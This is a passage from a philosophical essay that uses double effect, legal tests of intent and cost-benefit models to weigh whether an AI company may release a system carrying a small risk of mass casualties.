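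The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* applies double effect to a similar case. A company that sells a life-saving medicine to millions of people might foresee that a very small number will die from rare allergic reactions. Selling the medicine may be justified if the company aims to save many lives and does not intend the deaths. A small risk of death might be far less acceptable if the medicine only controlled acne.

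The makers of popular AI products face the same problem. Suppose a chatbot answers 500 million medical questions a year, and one answer in ten million leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. Its maker should expect about 50 deaths a year and can be practically certain of at least one. The chatbot is like the life-saving medicine if it also persuades thousands of people to go to hospital in time, and more like the acne cream if its main purpose is to make jokes about people's symptoms.

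The example company will probably cause no deaths but might cause 800 million, whereas the chatbot's maker will almost certainly cause a few deaths but has no chance of causing that many.

### How the law grades foresight

Courts have long had to decide how sure people must be of a harm before the law treats them like people who wanted it. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, distinguishes four states of mind:

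- A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object.
- They cause it knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.
- They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- They cause it negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not, and this was a gross departure from reasonable care.

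The greedy nephew acts purposely, however poor his chances of success. The tactical bomber causes the civilian deaths knowingly. If the example company's system killed people, the company would have acted neither purposely nor knowingly, since its staff thought the catastrophe unlikely, but it might have acted recklessly. The Code sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, and recklessness depends partly on why the person acted, so a 1% risk of death might be acceptable in surgery and reckless in a stunt.

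English law treats some foreseen results as intended. *Regina v. Woollin* (House of Lords, 1998) concerned a father who lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution didn't claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury it could find the intention required for murder if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him.

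The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn held that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Defendants who had no purpose to kill or seriously injure can be guilty of murder only if they foresaw death or serious injury as virtually certain.

Earlier judges had accepted much less than virtual certainty. When a woman named Hyam burned down her romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children, the Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two. Of the three judges in the majority, one asked whether she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable, another whether she knew it was probable, and the third whether she realised there was a serious risk of it. The choice of test would matter a great deal to the example company, because a 1% chance of 800 million deaths is far from virtual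 certainty, but many people would call it a serious risk.

Lord Steyn admitted that, under the strict test, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may escape a murder conviction, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. But he could still receive a life sentence for manslaughter.

American law on compensation for injuries has had to deal with statistical certainty more directly. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, another American Law Institute text, which courts often consult, says people intend a consequence if they aim at it or know it is substantially certain to follow. Taken literally, this definition would mean every large railway company intends to injure people, since its trains are sure to injure someone over the years.

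The Restatement's commentary therefore recommends applying the rule about substantial certainty only when defendants know that they will harm a particular person, or someone in a small group within a confined area. A developer who puts up a tall building can confidently predict that some workers will be seriously hurt, but does not intend their injuries.

### Knowing that someone will die and knowing who

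The legal scholar Kenneth Simons argued in 2012 that there is a moral reason for a limit of this kind. In his view, people who know that their act will seriously harm a particular individual are usually highly culpable, while a company that knows only that a large activity will harm some people is usually much less so, and may not be culpable at all.

We can see why by imagining that one company runs all five million errands. The company is now practically certain to send an uncle to his death, but each uncle is as safe as he was before, and each car is just as dry. If being sure that someone will die were enough to make the company a knowing killer, it could become innocent by splitting into five million smaller companies, even though the split wouldn't change any uncle's risk.

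A large company does have some duties that a single nephew doesn't. It can study its records and discover, for example, that nearly all the deaths happen on hilltops, which no nephew could have noticed. It could then prevent most of the deaths by refusing errands on hills.

A company's statistical knowledge can also become knowledge about individuals. Suppose the chatbot's maker finds in its logs that the chatbot has told 40 diabetic users to stop taking insulin, and that they are following its advice. The company now knows who is in danger and can contact them, so it could no longer defend itself by saying that 40 bad answers are very few out of 500 million.

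Simons's argument also works best when the risks are separate. If lightning kills one uncle, the others survive and their nephews still get the benefit of dry cars. But an AI catastrophe could destroy the benefits of earlier AI systems along with the people enjoying them. An industry therefore couldn't justify a series of releases by justifying each one separately, unless it counted those earlier benefits among the things each new release put at risk.

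### Why the legal lines do not settle the moral question

Suppose a second company releases a pollutant that gives everyone on Earth an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The average person's risk and the statistically expected number of deaths are the same as with the example company. But the polluter can be practically certain that about 8 million people will die, so under the *Model Penal Code* it acts knowingly, whereas the example company is at worst reckless.

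The Restatement's limit has a stranger result. Under tort law, the polluter does not intend to harm its victims because they are scattered across the world, although it may be liable on other grounds. The law treats this differently from firing a gun into a crowded lift while knowing that the shot will hit someone, which counts as intending harm.

People will disagree about whether the polluter or the example company behaves worse. The company will probably kill nobody, but society might never recover from losing 800 million people at once. We can't settle this disagreement with the legal categories, because courts developed them for other purposes, such as separating murder from manslaughter by a test that jurors can understand. Lord Steyn warned that "intent" doesn't necessarily mean the same thing throughout the criminal law. By his test for murder, a tactical bomber who is sure that civilians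 will die intends their deaths, which defenders of double effect deny.

Recklessness is the category closest to the example company's conduct, but it applies only to unjustifiable risks. A court would have to decide whether the medical benefits justified a 1% chance of 800 million deaths before calling the company reckless.

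## Whether intention affects what is permissible

Defenders of double effect think whether a company may take a risk should depend partly on whether it intends the harm. Their critics say it should depend on how likely the harm is, how many people would die and what the benefits are, and that intention matters at most for judging the character of the people who run the company. If the critics are right, the example company's dread of a catastrophe does not make its release easier to justify.

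### Responsibility for what we foresee

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, proposed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that intended consequences should include all those an agent foresees as certain or probable. He reasoned, in a passage Chappell quotes, that "we cannot evade responsibility for any foreseen consequence of our acts" by pleading that we never wanted it.

Intending a result can't be defined as expecting it. In Chappell's example, a cyclist going out for a ride knows that the trip will slightly change the local health service's exercise statistics, but doesn't intend to change them. People can also intend a result without expecting it, as in McMahan's example of the greedy nephew.

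Sidgwick's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, and a defender of double effect can accept it. Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, agrees that someone who foresees a bad effect of her action is responsible for it. Sidgwick's definition, read literally, doesn't cover the example company, because a 1% chance is neither certain nor probable, but his reason for the definition still applies. If "we didn't want this" is no excuse for deaths a company expected, it is hard to see why it should excuse deaths the company knowingly risked.

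In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe answered Sidgwick with the argument she later used to defend the ban on murder. She gave the example of a man who must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he can't support his child. On Sidgwick's view, he could only weigh one evil against the other. Anscombe held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, but not for those of their good ones.

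Chappell defends a similar limit on responsibility. When Thomas More defied Henry VIII, he knew that his wife would probably lose her husband, but it was the king who took him from her. Similarly, a government that refuses to pay a terrorist's ransom doesn't kill the hostages. If we were responsible for everything we could foresee and prevent, the terrorist would be right to say that the government had left him no alternative.

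The example company differs from these people in two ways. First, More and the man facing prison were refusing to do wrong, whereas the company can keep its system in the laboratory without being made to do anything disgraceful. Second, More's death and the hostages' deaths were other people's choices. An AI catastrophe could also be someone else's choice if a criminal used the system to make a weapon, but not if the company lost control of it. Anscombe's rule doesn't help the company until someone has shown that the release is a good action, and the risk is the main reason to doubt that it is.

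### The act and the agent's reasons

In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon reports Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection to the view that intention affects what is permissible. A dying patient is in great pain, and the only drug that will relieve it will also kill him. He wants to take it. One doctor would give it to him to end his pain, while another dislikes him and would relish his death. Thomson thinks it absurd to say that only the first doctor may give the drug, and that the patient must wait if she isn't on duty. The second doctor is a worse person, but that doesn't settle whether she may treat him.

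The same objection applies to bombers if we make their acts identical. Suppose either of two pilots could fly a raid on a munitions factory, in the same plane with the same bombs. Both know that the raid will kill the same people living nearby and that these deaths will damage the enemy's morale. One pilot wants to destroy the factory, and the other wants the deaths. In Scanlon's version, a commander describes such a raid to the Prime Minister and asks whether it is morally permissible. The Prime Minister would hardly reply that it depends on the commander's intention.

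The two bombers in the usual example differ in more than their intentions, because the terror bomber has no military target. Scanlon thinks this explains why the terror raid is wrong. In war, people may use deadly force only for a military objective, and they must take care to spare civilians and not kill more of them than the objective's importance justifies. A munitions factory is a military objective, but civilians are not, even if killing them would shorten the war. So the terror raid has no justification, whatever the pilot intends.

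Scanlon believes that people mistake this for a fact about intention because they use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. Suppose I ask why I shouldn't break a promise that has become expensive to keep. You would tell me that I promised, not that I would be acting for my own benefit. If I broke it anyway, you might fairly criticise me for putting money first, but my act would be wrong because of the promise. Similarly, someone advising the example company should talk about the 800 million people and the size of the benefits. The directors' greed or anxiety is relevant to judging them, but it doesn't give the company a reason for or against the release.

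Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, asks how the two pilots could differ in intention if they had the same beliefs. Suppose both think that destroying the factory and killing the children in the school next door would each weaken the enemy, and that they can't do one without the other. Both want only to win the war. A defender can answer that the pilots would behave differently if the school were empty, since only one of them would still see a reason to fly. That may be enough to give them different intentions, but they would differ only in how they would act in a situation neither of them faces. Di Nucci also says that when he tested people's reactions to the usual pair of bombers, he found no evidence that they saw a moral difference, so philosophers should be wary of treating that difference as obvious.

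One of Scanlon's own cases is harder for his view to explain. You are driving home when you hear that a car carrying urgent medicine has broken down on a quiet road nearby. You could easily restart it and save the patient who needs the medicine, but if he dies soon, surgeons can use his organs to save five others. You may not drive on and let him die, although you could if five other people needed your help on another road. The obvious explanation is that you would intend his death in the first case and only foresee it in the second.

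Scanlon replies that the duty to rescue has exceptions, but that other people's need for someone's organs isn't one of them. People have a special claim to their own bodies, so nobody can demand an exception that treats those bodies as a common resource. This explains the case without mentioning intention. A defender of double effect could object that Scanlon has only renamed the doctrine, since he too denies that a death can be justified by its usefulness. But Scanlon's rule concerns which benefits can justify a death, so it applies equally to a driver who loves the patient and one who hates him.

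Scanlon admits that his rule isn't finished. If a trolley's side track loops back towards the five, diverting the trolley onto it saves them only because the trolley hits the one person on the loop. Many people think this is permissible, even though his being hit is useful. Scanlon also leaves open whether intention ever makes an act wrong. He describes a friend who lets you explain your plan for winning an election while she secretly intends to run for the same post. She wrongs you, but he thinks the basic wrong is that she lets you confide in her on a false assumption. A company would wrong people in the same way if it invited them to help make its system safe while planning to use what they told it to make the system more addictive.

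### Whether other principles do the work

The philosophers Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre have argued that people credit double effect with work that other principles do. As McIntyre explains in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the proportionality condition requires a serious enough reason for causing the harm but does not specify what counts as one. We need principles about the particular kind of harm to decide that, and once we have them, they seem to justify the act without the doctrine.

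Pain relief is a good test because so many people use it to illustrate double effect. McIntyre points out that the standard example rests on a medical myth, since properly adjusted doses of opioids rarely suppress breathing and don't usually hasten death. Doctors sometimes sedate dying patients until they die, without giving them food or water. This is justified because the patient is dying, nothing else controls the pain, and the patient or a representative agrees. A patient who wants every remaining hour with her family is entitled to that time, and a doctor who shortened her life without her consent couldn't defend himself by saying he intended only to relieve her pain.

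McIntyre makes the same complaint about the tactical bomber. Philosophers who call the bomber's raid permissible almost never ask whether he warned anybody. The International Committee of the Red Cross's rules of war require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and move those under their control away from military targets where feasible.

In the case of AI, the objection is that calling a catastrophe a side effect leaves out most of what we need to know, such as whether the company warned people of the danger and whether they had any say in it.

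Some defenders would agree, because they never thought the doctrine could justify an act by itself. In a 1982 lecture, Anscombe proposed what she called the principle of side effects. Rovie (2006), in *Reevaluating The Historical Evolution of Double Effect*, considers it the closest modern version of what Aquinas meant. According to McIntyre, Anscombe's position doesn't even give a bystander permission to switch the trolley. On this reading, showing that a death is a side effect removes only one objection, the ban on intentional killing.

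The modest version is still useful. The Red Cross rules forbid attacks that target civilians, and a terror bomber would violate them even after warning the city. Murphy adds that McIntyre and other critics neglect the doctrine's first condition, that the act itself must not be bad. He takes this condition to be about the type of act, and argues that we can't identify the type until we know what the person is doing intentionally. If he is right, the particular principles that Davis and McIntyre rely on already contain some judgements about intention.

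### Nye's eleven steps

Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, offers the argument that matters most for companies, because it threatens the whole idea that side effects are easier to justify. He begins with a trolley that will kill five children unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one child, Bugsy. In a study Nye cites, 90% of people said that switching it was permissible, while 92% said it was wrong to cut up one person for organs that would save five. Nye turns the first case into the second by changing one detail at a time:

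1. The switch moves a piece of track, so that the trolley swerves away from the five. The same piece now guides a second trolley into Bugsy.
2. A button moves two different pieces of track, with the same results.
3. The second trolley is parked until the button starts it.
4. The five now face a missile. Your button drops a plane's front bombs on the missile and its rear bombs on Bugsy's house, where they set off chemicals that kill him.
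5. The rear bombs are duds, and crush Bugsy instead.
6. A single bomb destroys the missile and also kills Bugsy, who lives nearby.
7. The missile's crew will surrender if they think you have killed a child they care about. You explode bombs over a hospital where they wrongly believe that child is. Bugsy is inside.
8. The crew care about Bugsy and know that he is in the hospital. They surrender when they see the explosion.
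9. The crew surrender only when they see Bugsy's body.

The ninth case is terror bombing, and two more changes lead to the organ transplant. Nye claims that none of the eleven changes matters morally, just as a change in the colour of Bugsy's skin would not.

To test each change, Nye adds another option. At the third step, for example, you could save the five by sending a moving trolley into two children, Freddy and Suzy, or by starting a parked trolley that will kill only Bugsy. If starting a parked trolley were forbidden and redirecting a moving one were not, you should kill Freddy and Suzy rather than Bugsy. Nye asks how you would explain that to the children's parents.

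Someone might object that each change matters a little and that together they matter a lot. Nye replies that if eleven changes make up the whole difference, at least one of them must account for at least an eleventh of it. But he thinks none of them could justify adding a one-in-eleven risk of killing a child, or taking seven years from the life of a child who would otherwise live another 77.

If the argument works, we have to treat the trolley and the transplant alike, either by permitting both and giving up the idea of a special constraint on harming people, or by applying the constraint to side effects as strictly as to means. Nye leans towards the second without claiming to have proved it.

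Nye's best support comes from another of Foot's cases. Five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by driving over someone who is trapped in the road. You don't need him to die in order to save them, but Nye finds driving over him about as abhorrent as taking his organs. The example company resembles this driver more than the bystander at the switch, because it is hurrying to help people who need its medicines and may harm the farmer who has never used a computer in the process.

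An AI company will reply that it probably won't cause a catastrophe. Nye agrees that probability matters, and thinks it explains much of the appeal of double effect. A successful intentional attack on people is sure to harm them, while its benefits are often doubtful. Harmful side effects are often much less likely than the benefits of the act that causes them. He cites a finding that fewer than 1% of the American military's pre-planned air and artillery operations caused collateral damage. But the low odds would count in the company's favor just as much if it wanted the catastrophe.

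Nye also suggests using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to weigh the chance that an act will inflict harm. On the simplest version, a 1% chance of killing someone counts 1% as much as certainly killing them. Nye doesn't propose a ratio of lives saved to lives lost, but suppose the constraint forbids killing one person unless that saves at least ten others. The company's statistically expected death toll is 8 million, so its medicines would have to save at least 80 million people. If the constraint didn't apply to side effects, saving slightly more than 8 million might be enough. Any ratio above one to one would make the release harder to justify.

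Applying the constraint this strictly has drawbacks. McMahan has argued that the constraint would commit us to pacifism in practice, since modern wars always kill civilians. It might also rule out a good deal of ordinary industry. Nye answers that this depends on how strict the constraint is. He is more worried that it gives too much weight to luck. The trolley happens to be heading for the five, and the constraint protects Bugsy because he happens to be somewhere else. Similarly, if a healthy farmer will be safe and a cancer patient will die if the company does nothing, the patient could ask why it owes more to the farmer than to her.

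Opponents should probably resist the argument at the eighth step. In the first seven cases, Bugsy contributes nothing to the rescue, but in the eighth the rescue works only because he is in the hospital, and Quinn says this is where you begin to use him. Nye imagines a pilot who is about to bomb the hospital when he learns that the crew now know it is Bugsy inside. The bombs will kill the same child and save the same five, so it seems ridiculous for the pilot to turn back. But it would also seem strange to let him go ahead once his plan depends on having a child under the bombs. Nye calls his argument conclusive, which is too strong, but he does show that many of the differences philosophers have pointed to, such as whether a threat was already moving, are far too trivial to make one killing permissible and another forbidden.

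### Four ways to defend the doctrine

In *Degrees of Double Effect*, Wedgwood (2009) defends the milder kind of double effect, which has no absolute bans. He claims that, other things equal, bringing about a bad result by carrying out an intention to do so is worse than bringing it about while only foreseeing it.

This makes Nye's tests easier to pass. Wedgwood can agree that you should kill Bugsy rather than Freddy and Suzy, because an extra death matters more than the difference in intention. Nye can respond by asking whether that difference would justify even a tiny extra risk to a child. People's judgements are less clear here. Given two ways of saving five lives, someone might well accept an extra one-in-a-thousand risk to a child to avoid using another child's death as a means, and wouldn't obviously be making a mistake.

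Wedgwood's claim helps companies less than it appears to. It implies that an intended catastrophe is worse than an unintended one, but this may be because intending a harm counts heavily against an act, rather than because not intending it counts in the act's favour. Someone could accept everything he says and still think that the ordinary objection to killing 800 million people applies in full to the example company.

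Replying to Thomson in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) argues that she and other critics misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine. He distinguishes a type, such as the letter A, from a token, such as one particular A on a page. He thinks the natural way to apply the doctrine is to ask whether a type of action has an acceptable plan behind it, one that achieves a good enough end without using the harm as a means. If it does, a particular agent may perform that action even if his own reasons are vile.

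On this reading, both of Thomson's doctors may give the drug, and both pilots may bomb the factory if the raid is otherwise justified. But nobody may bomb a city that has no military target, because any plan that makes sense of the raid depends on killing civilians. This answers the objection that the doctrine is absurd. It also brings FitzPatrick very close to Scanlon, since both now consider what could justify the act and ignore what the agent was thinking. They still disagree about why the terror raid is wrong. FitzPatrick thinks it is wrong because the deaths are a means, while Scanlon thinks it is wrong because no principle that people could reasonably accept would count those deaths as a benefit.

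In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) defend a version of Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency, but drop his restriction to acts that would violate some other right anyway. They base the distinction on what they call an independent right, which protects people against direct agency whatever other rights they have. This helps with the case of Billy, who had no right to be rescued.

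If there is such a right, Thomson is wrong to think that intention reveals only the agent's character. The victim has a complaint about what someone did to him, which is that they used him. Nye doubts that this complaint is very serious. We say "he was just using me" about a man who takes a woman on a date to make his wife jealous, but the phrase would be a bizarre understatement if he took her out to steal her kidney. Nye is right about how we talk, but people can still think that stealing her kidney was worse than injuring her by careless driving, even if they have no good phrase for the reason. Whether or not the complaint is serious, the farmer can't make it about the example company, because the company isn't using him.

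Thomson also objects that people who follow the doctrine look inward when they should be looking at the situation. Chappell answers that intentions aren't hidden inside us. When a thirsty man crosses the road feeling for his wallet and pushes open the door of a pub, we can see that he intends to get a drink, and if he denied it he could be wrong. So we can judge an act by its intention without guessing at private thoughts, especially when a company has left years of budgets and plans as evidence.

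This answer works for most acts but not for Thomson's hardest cases. Chappell accepts that two people can make the same movements with different intentions, and imagines a rescuer and a rapist running towards the same woman. Evidence about their past can tell us which is which, but not whether an act could be permissible for only one of two people who would do exactly the same thing from start to finish. Chappell also warns that philosophers have overused the doctrine. It adds nothing, for example, to the judgment that a pilot whose plane is bound to crash into innocent people should crash it where it will kill the fewest.

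### Two companies and one system

Suppose a second company has an exact copy of the example company's system and plans the same release, with the same safeguards, medical benefits and 1% risk of killing 800 million people. The example company's directors dread the catastrophe, but the second company's directors hope for it because they think the Earth has too many people.

A company can hope for a result without intending it. If the rival is releasing the system for the revenue, and would be just as keen to release a safe one, the catastrophe isn't part of its plan. Double effect then treats the two releases alike, however repulsive the directors' hopes are. The doctrine can distinguish between the companies only if the rival is releasing the system because it might kill people, and would cancel the release if its engineers removed the danger. In that case the rival, like the greedy nephew,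 intends a result it doesn't expect.

For Anscombe, the rival's release would then be attempted murder, which no number of cures could justify. The example company's release might still be wrong, but for another reason. In Wedgwood's version, the rival's intention counts against its release but doesn't necessarily make it impermissible. If the benefits were only just enough to justify an unintended risk of this size, the example company could permissibly go ahead but its rival could not.

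This has the awkward consequence that if the rival had the only copy of the system, patients would have to go without its medicines because of what the directors wanted, just as Thomson's patient would have to wait for a kinder doctor. Wedgwood could reply that the directors should hand the system to someone who would release it for the patients' sake. That is good advice, but the patients and the farmer would be no better or worse off if the new owners did exactly what the old ones had planned.

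Scanlon and Thomson would judge both companies' releases the same way. The medicines could justify the release whatever the directors thought of them, and any deaths the directors hoped for could never count as a benefit. FitzPatrick's version of double effect probably agrees, since the example company shows that this type of release can follow a plan that doesn't require anyone to die. Nye's version also treats the companies alike, but requires much larger benefits from both. So the critics of double effect don't necessarily make the example company's release harder to justify. Scanlon's argument leaves open how much benefit the company needs, and a strict enough defender of double effect could demand more than a lenient critic.

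The theories disagree much less about blame. Nearly everyone can say that the rival's directors are worse people, because they want innocent people to die as an end in itself. It is less clear that blame depends on the difference between a means and a side effect. Scanlon reports Bennett's doubt that someone who regretfully uses a death as a means to a good end is worse than someone who regretfully accepts the same death as a side effect. The example company's directors may also deserve a great deal of blame if the benefits are too small to justify the risk, because they understood the risk, were horrified by it and went ahead.

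The public can have the right to stop a company without first judging its directors. If a 1% risk of 800 million deaths is too high for these benefits, people can object to having that risk imposed on them, and neither company's attitude toward the deaths answers that objection. Under all of these theories, the public could then stop both releases, by law if possible. The theories give different answers only if the benefits would justify the risk when nobody intended the harm. In that case, Anscombe and Wedgwood could support stopping only the rival, while Scanlon would need some further reason to stop it.

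The two companies run the same risk only by stipulation, and in practice their risks would differ. If a dangerous fault appeared a month after the release, the example company would hurry to repair it, while its rival would have a reason to leave it alone or make it worse. A regulator who discovered what the rival's directors wanted should therefore stop trusting their 1% estimate and their promises about safeguards. Scanlon can accept this, because the regulator would be using the directors' intentions as evidence of how dangerous the release was. The example company's dread is also evidence, but weaker, since people who dread a disaster can still cut corners when a competitor is about to overtake them.

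## Weighing the benefits against the foreseen harm

The example company can meet most of Mangan's conditions fairly easily, because nobody's death helps it earn revenue or cure disease. Its defence therefore depends mainly on the proportionality condition.

### What makes a reason proportionate

Catholic writers have tried to say what an agent should look at. Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, credits five standards to the manualists, who wrote the textbooks from which priests learned moral theology:

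- how bad the effect is
- how far it depends on the act
- how close it is to the act
- how certain it is
- how strong a duty the agent has to prevent it

The criterion of certainty favours the example company, because its staff think the catastrophe unlikely. Closeness may also favour it, if a great deal would have to happen between the release and the first death. But the effect could hardly be worse, and the company has a stronger duty than anyone else to prevent it, just as a dog's owner has a stronger duty than the neighbours to stop the dog biting. How far the catastrophe depends on the release is less clear, because a rival might build a similar system.

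The standards are unweighted, so two people could agree on everything in the previous paragraph and still disagree about the release. Cataldo describes double effect as a threshold test, not a comprehensive moral principle.

Proportion also has an older meaning, from Aquinas's limit on force in self-defence. Cataldo treats excessive force as evidence that the killing was not incidental. Similarly, if a company ran a 1% risk of catastrophe to get medicines that a small, specialised system could have found, an investigator could reasonably ask whether the company wanted the medicines or a lead over its rivals.

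### Whether profit is a good enough reason

Business ethicists have debated how to weigh benefits against foreseen harm in the case of drugs that kill some of the people who take them. In 1997 Manuel Velasquez and F. Neil Brady concluded that double effect lets a company sell a potentially fatal drug only if the drug also saves lives. Masek (2000), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect, Deadly Drugs, and Business Ethics*, objects that their rule would also forbid the sale of cars and alcohol.

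Masek imagines a drug called Virilium that might cause severe nausea in one version of the case and death in another. He concludes that the company may sell it in both versions, even if it saves no lives, provided that it warns its customers. He thinks free markets are often the best way to compare a product's good and bad effects. An adult who knows the danger and still buys the drug has presumably decided that it is worth the risk. Masek excludes children and others who can't make such decisions.

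One of Masek's examples is the painkiller Tylenol. In 1982 several people died after taking Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide, and the manufacturer replaced the capsules with tamper-proof caplets. Masek suggests that if the company had sold both, the capsules would probably have made no profit, because customers who knew about the poisonings would have compared the two products for themselves.

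Patrick Tully objected that Masek's account is too permissive and makes double effect irrelevant to decisions about selling harmful products. In *Deadly Drugs and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Masek (2006) replied that Tully had misread him, and that the doctrine does restrict how companies market some dangerous drugs. Tully has a point about ordinary sales, where whether the sale is acceptable seems to depend almost entirely on the warning and the customer's choice. But the doctrine still matters when a seller needs the harm. Foot's gravediggers, who wanted people to die, could not have made their poisoned oil acceptable by labeling it.

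In Masek's argument, profit is some evidence that customers value the product, but the good the product does them is what justifies the risk. If one company profits from Virilium because customers understand the danger and want the drug anyway, and another makes the same profit by hiding the danger, only the first has a proportionate reason for selling it.

Profit also pays wages and pensions, which are real benefits. They are small compared with lives, though, and investors and staff could often earn nearly as much from something safer. If a company says its revenue will pay for medical research, it can count the good that the research does, but it can't count the revenue as a separate benefit.

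The market stops being good evidence when people who never buy the product bear the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives figures for estimating what the market leaves out. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth about $100,000 to each person. The example company imposes an average risk of one in a thousand, so by the same standard it would owe each person $10,000. For 8 billion people that comes to $80 trillion, more than the United States produces in two years.

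This calculation uses an American price for everyone. People in poor countries would accept less money for the same risk, but mainly because they have less, and that is a bad reason to put a lower price on the farmer's death. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a 0.3% risk of death. The example company's risk to the average person is a third as large.

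### Benefits to customers and harm to everyone else

We sometimes let one group benefit from endangering another. Aeroplanes occasionally crash on people who have never flown, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to ban flying. But the risk to any one person on the ground is very small. Most people on the ground also gain something from aviation, such as medicines that arrive by air, and the airline can compensate victims' families after a crash.

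The farmer who has never used a computer faces a far higher risk, and after 800 million deaths there might be no company left to pay his family. His complaint is that he is taking the risk for other people. The company could partly answer it by committing, before the release, to supply the medicines in places like his village at a price people there can afford.

The size of the benefit to each person also matters. Suppose a chatbot saves a billion people half an hour each. Together they gain about 57,000 years, or roughly 700 lifetimes. Few people would think this justified killing 700 strangers, because nobody gains anything comparable to what each stranger loses. The example company should therefore count the patients it cures and leave out the time customers save writing emails.

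### Eight million expected deaths

A 1% chance of 800 million deaths is 8 million expected deaths. Suppose the benefits must be worth at least twice the expected harm when the agency is indirect, and at least ten times when it is direct. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what a constraint would require.

Nearly all the people the company endangers would be victims of indirect agency, so the weaker constraint applies. Its medicines would still have to do as much good as saving 16 million lives, compared with 80 million if the company were using its victims.

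In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. To save 16 million lives, the medicines would have to prevent one in ten of these deaths for about two years and seven months. A system that transformed medicine might do this, but one that produced a few good cancer drugs almost certainly would not.

Three details make the target harder to reach. The medicines will arrive only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so they must save nearly 16.2 million people when it doesn't, to average 16 million overall. If other researchers would have found the same cure three years later, the company can claim credit only for the benefits during those three years. And many patients are old, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, so 8 million deaths would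 mean 320 million lost years of life. If the medicines must add twice that many years and the average patient gains five, they must reach 128 million patients.

Expected deaths are a convenient measure, but they don't count other harms, such as the loss of hospitals, food and government that survivors could face if 800 million people died at once. The total also doesn't show who bears the risk or whether they agreed to it, and it looks more exact than it is. The medicines would have to save another 16 million lives for each percentage point of risk that the staff have missed.

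Optimistic estimates of the benefits can also distort the comparison. A 1% chance of saving 1.6 billion people has the same expected value as saving 16 million for certain, so a company could pass the test by citing a speculative cure that would save enough people. The company should have to support its estimate of the benefits with evidence as strong as it would want for the risk.

### Growth against extinction

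In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1% for illustration.

He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and gains 10%. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more dollars. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the cost and the gain are then equal.

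The result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the planner uses AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%. If the annual risk of extinction is 2%, the planner never starts in either case, because the first year's loss of 12% would exceed its gain of 10%.

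Jones's second model is closer to a release decision because the whole risk comes at the start. The planner goes ahead if welfare with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, is greater than welfare without it. If AI only speeds up growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on which of two rates Jones assumes for how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Infinite wealth would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because both rates cap how much money can improve a life. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%.

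Jones's planner has no special objection to killing people, and a believer in double effect would want to add such an objection. Let *r* be the risk, *W* welfare without AI and *V* welfare if AI succeeds. The planner then needs (1 − *r*)(*V* − *W*) to be at least *k* × *r* × *W*, where *k* is the multiple of the harm that the benefits must reach. Setting *k* at 1 gives Jones's own limits, and the other columns set it at 2 and 10.

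| What AI brings | How quickly money loses its value | Jones's limit | Limit with a factor of 2 | Limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Quickly | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Faster growth | Very quickly | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | Quickly | 29% | 17% | 3.9% |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | Very quickly | 26.5% | 15% | 3.5% |

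The adjusted limits are rough, partly because Jones counts the welfare of people not yet born, whom a constraint against killing may not protect.

The example company seems to pass easily. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad, so a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity counts the same as a 0.1% chance of extinction, which is below every limit in the table. But the limits in the table are based on AI making the world economy grow at 10% a year, and the company can't claim all of that benefit for one release while counting only that release's share of the risk. Jones also admits that many people would consider extinction worse than an equivalent number of separate deaths, which would lower the limits.

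Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. In Jones's model, if AI increases wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives the future more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

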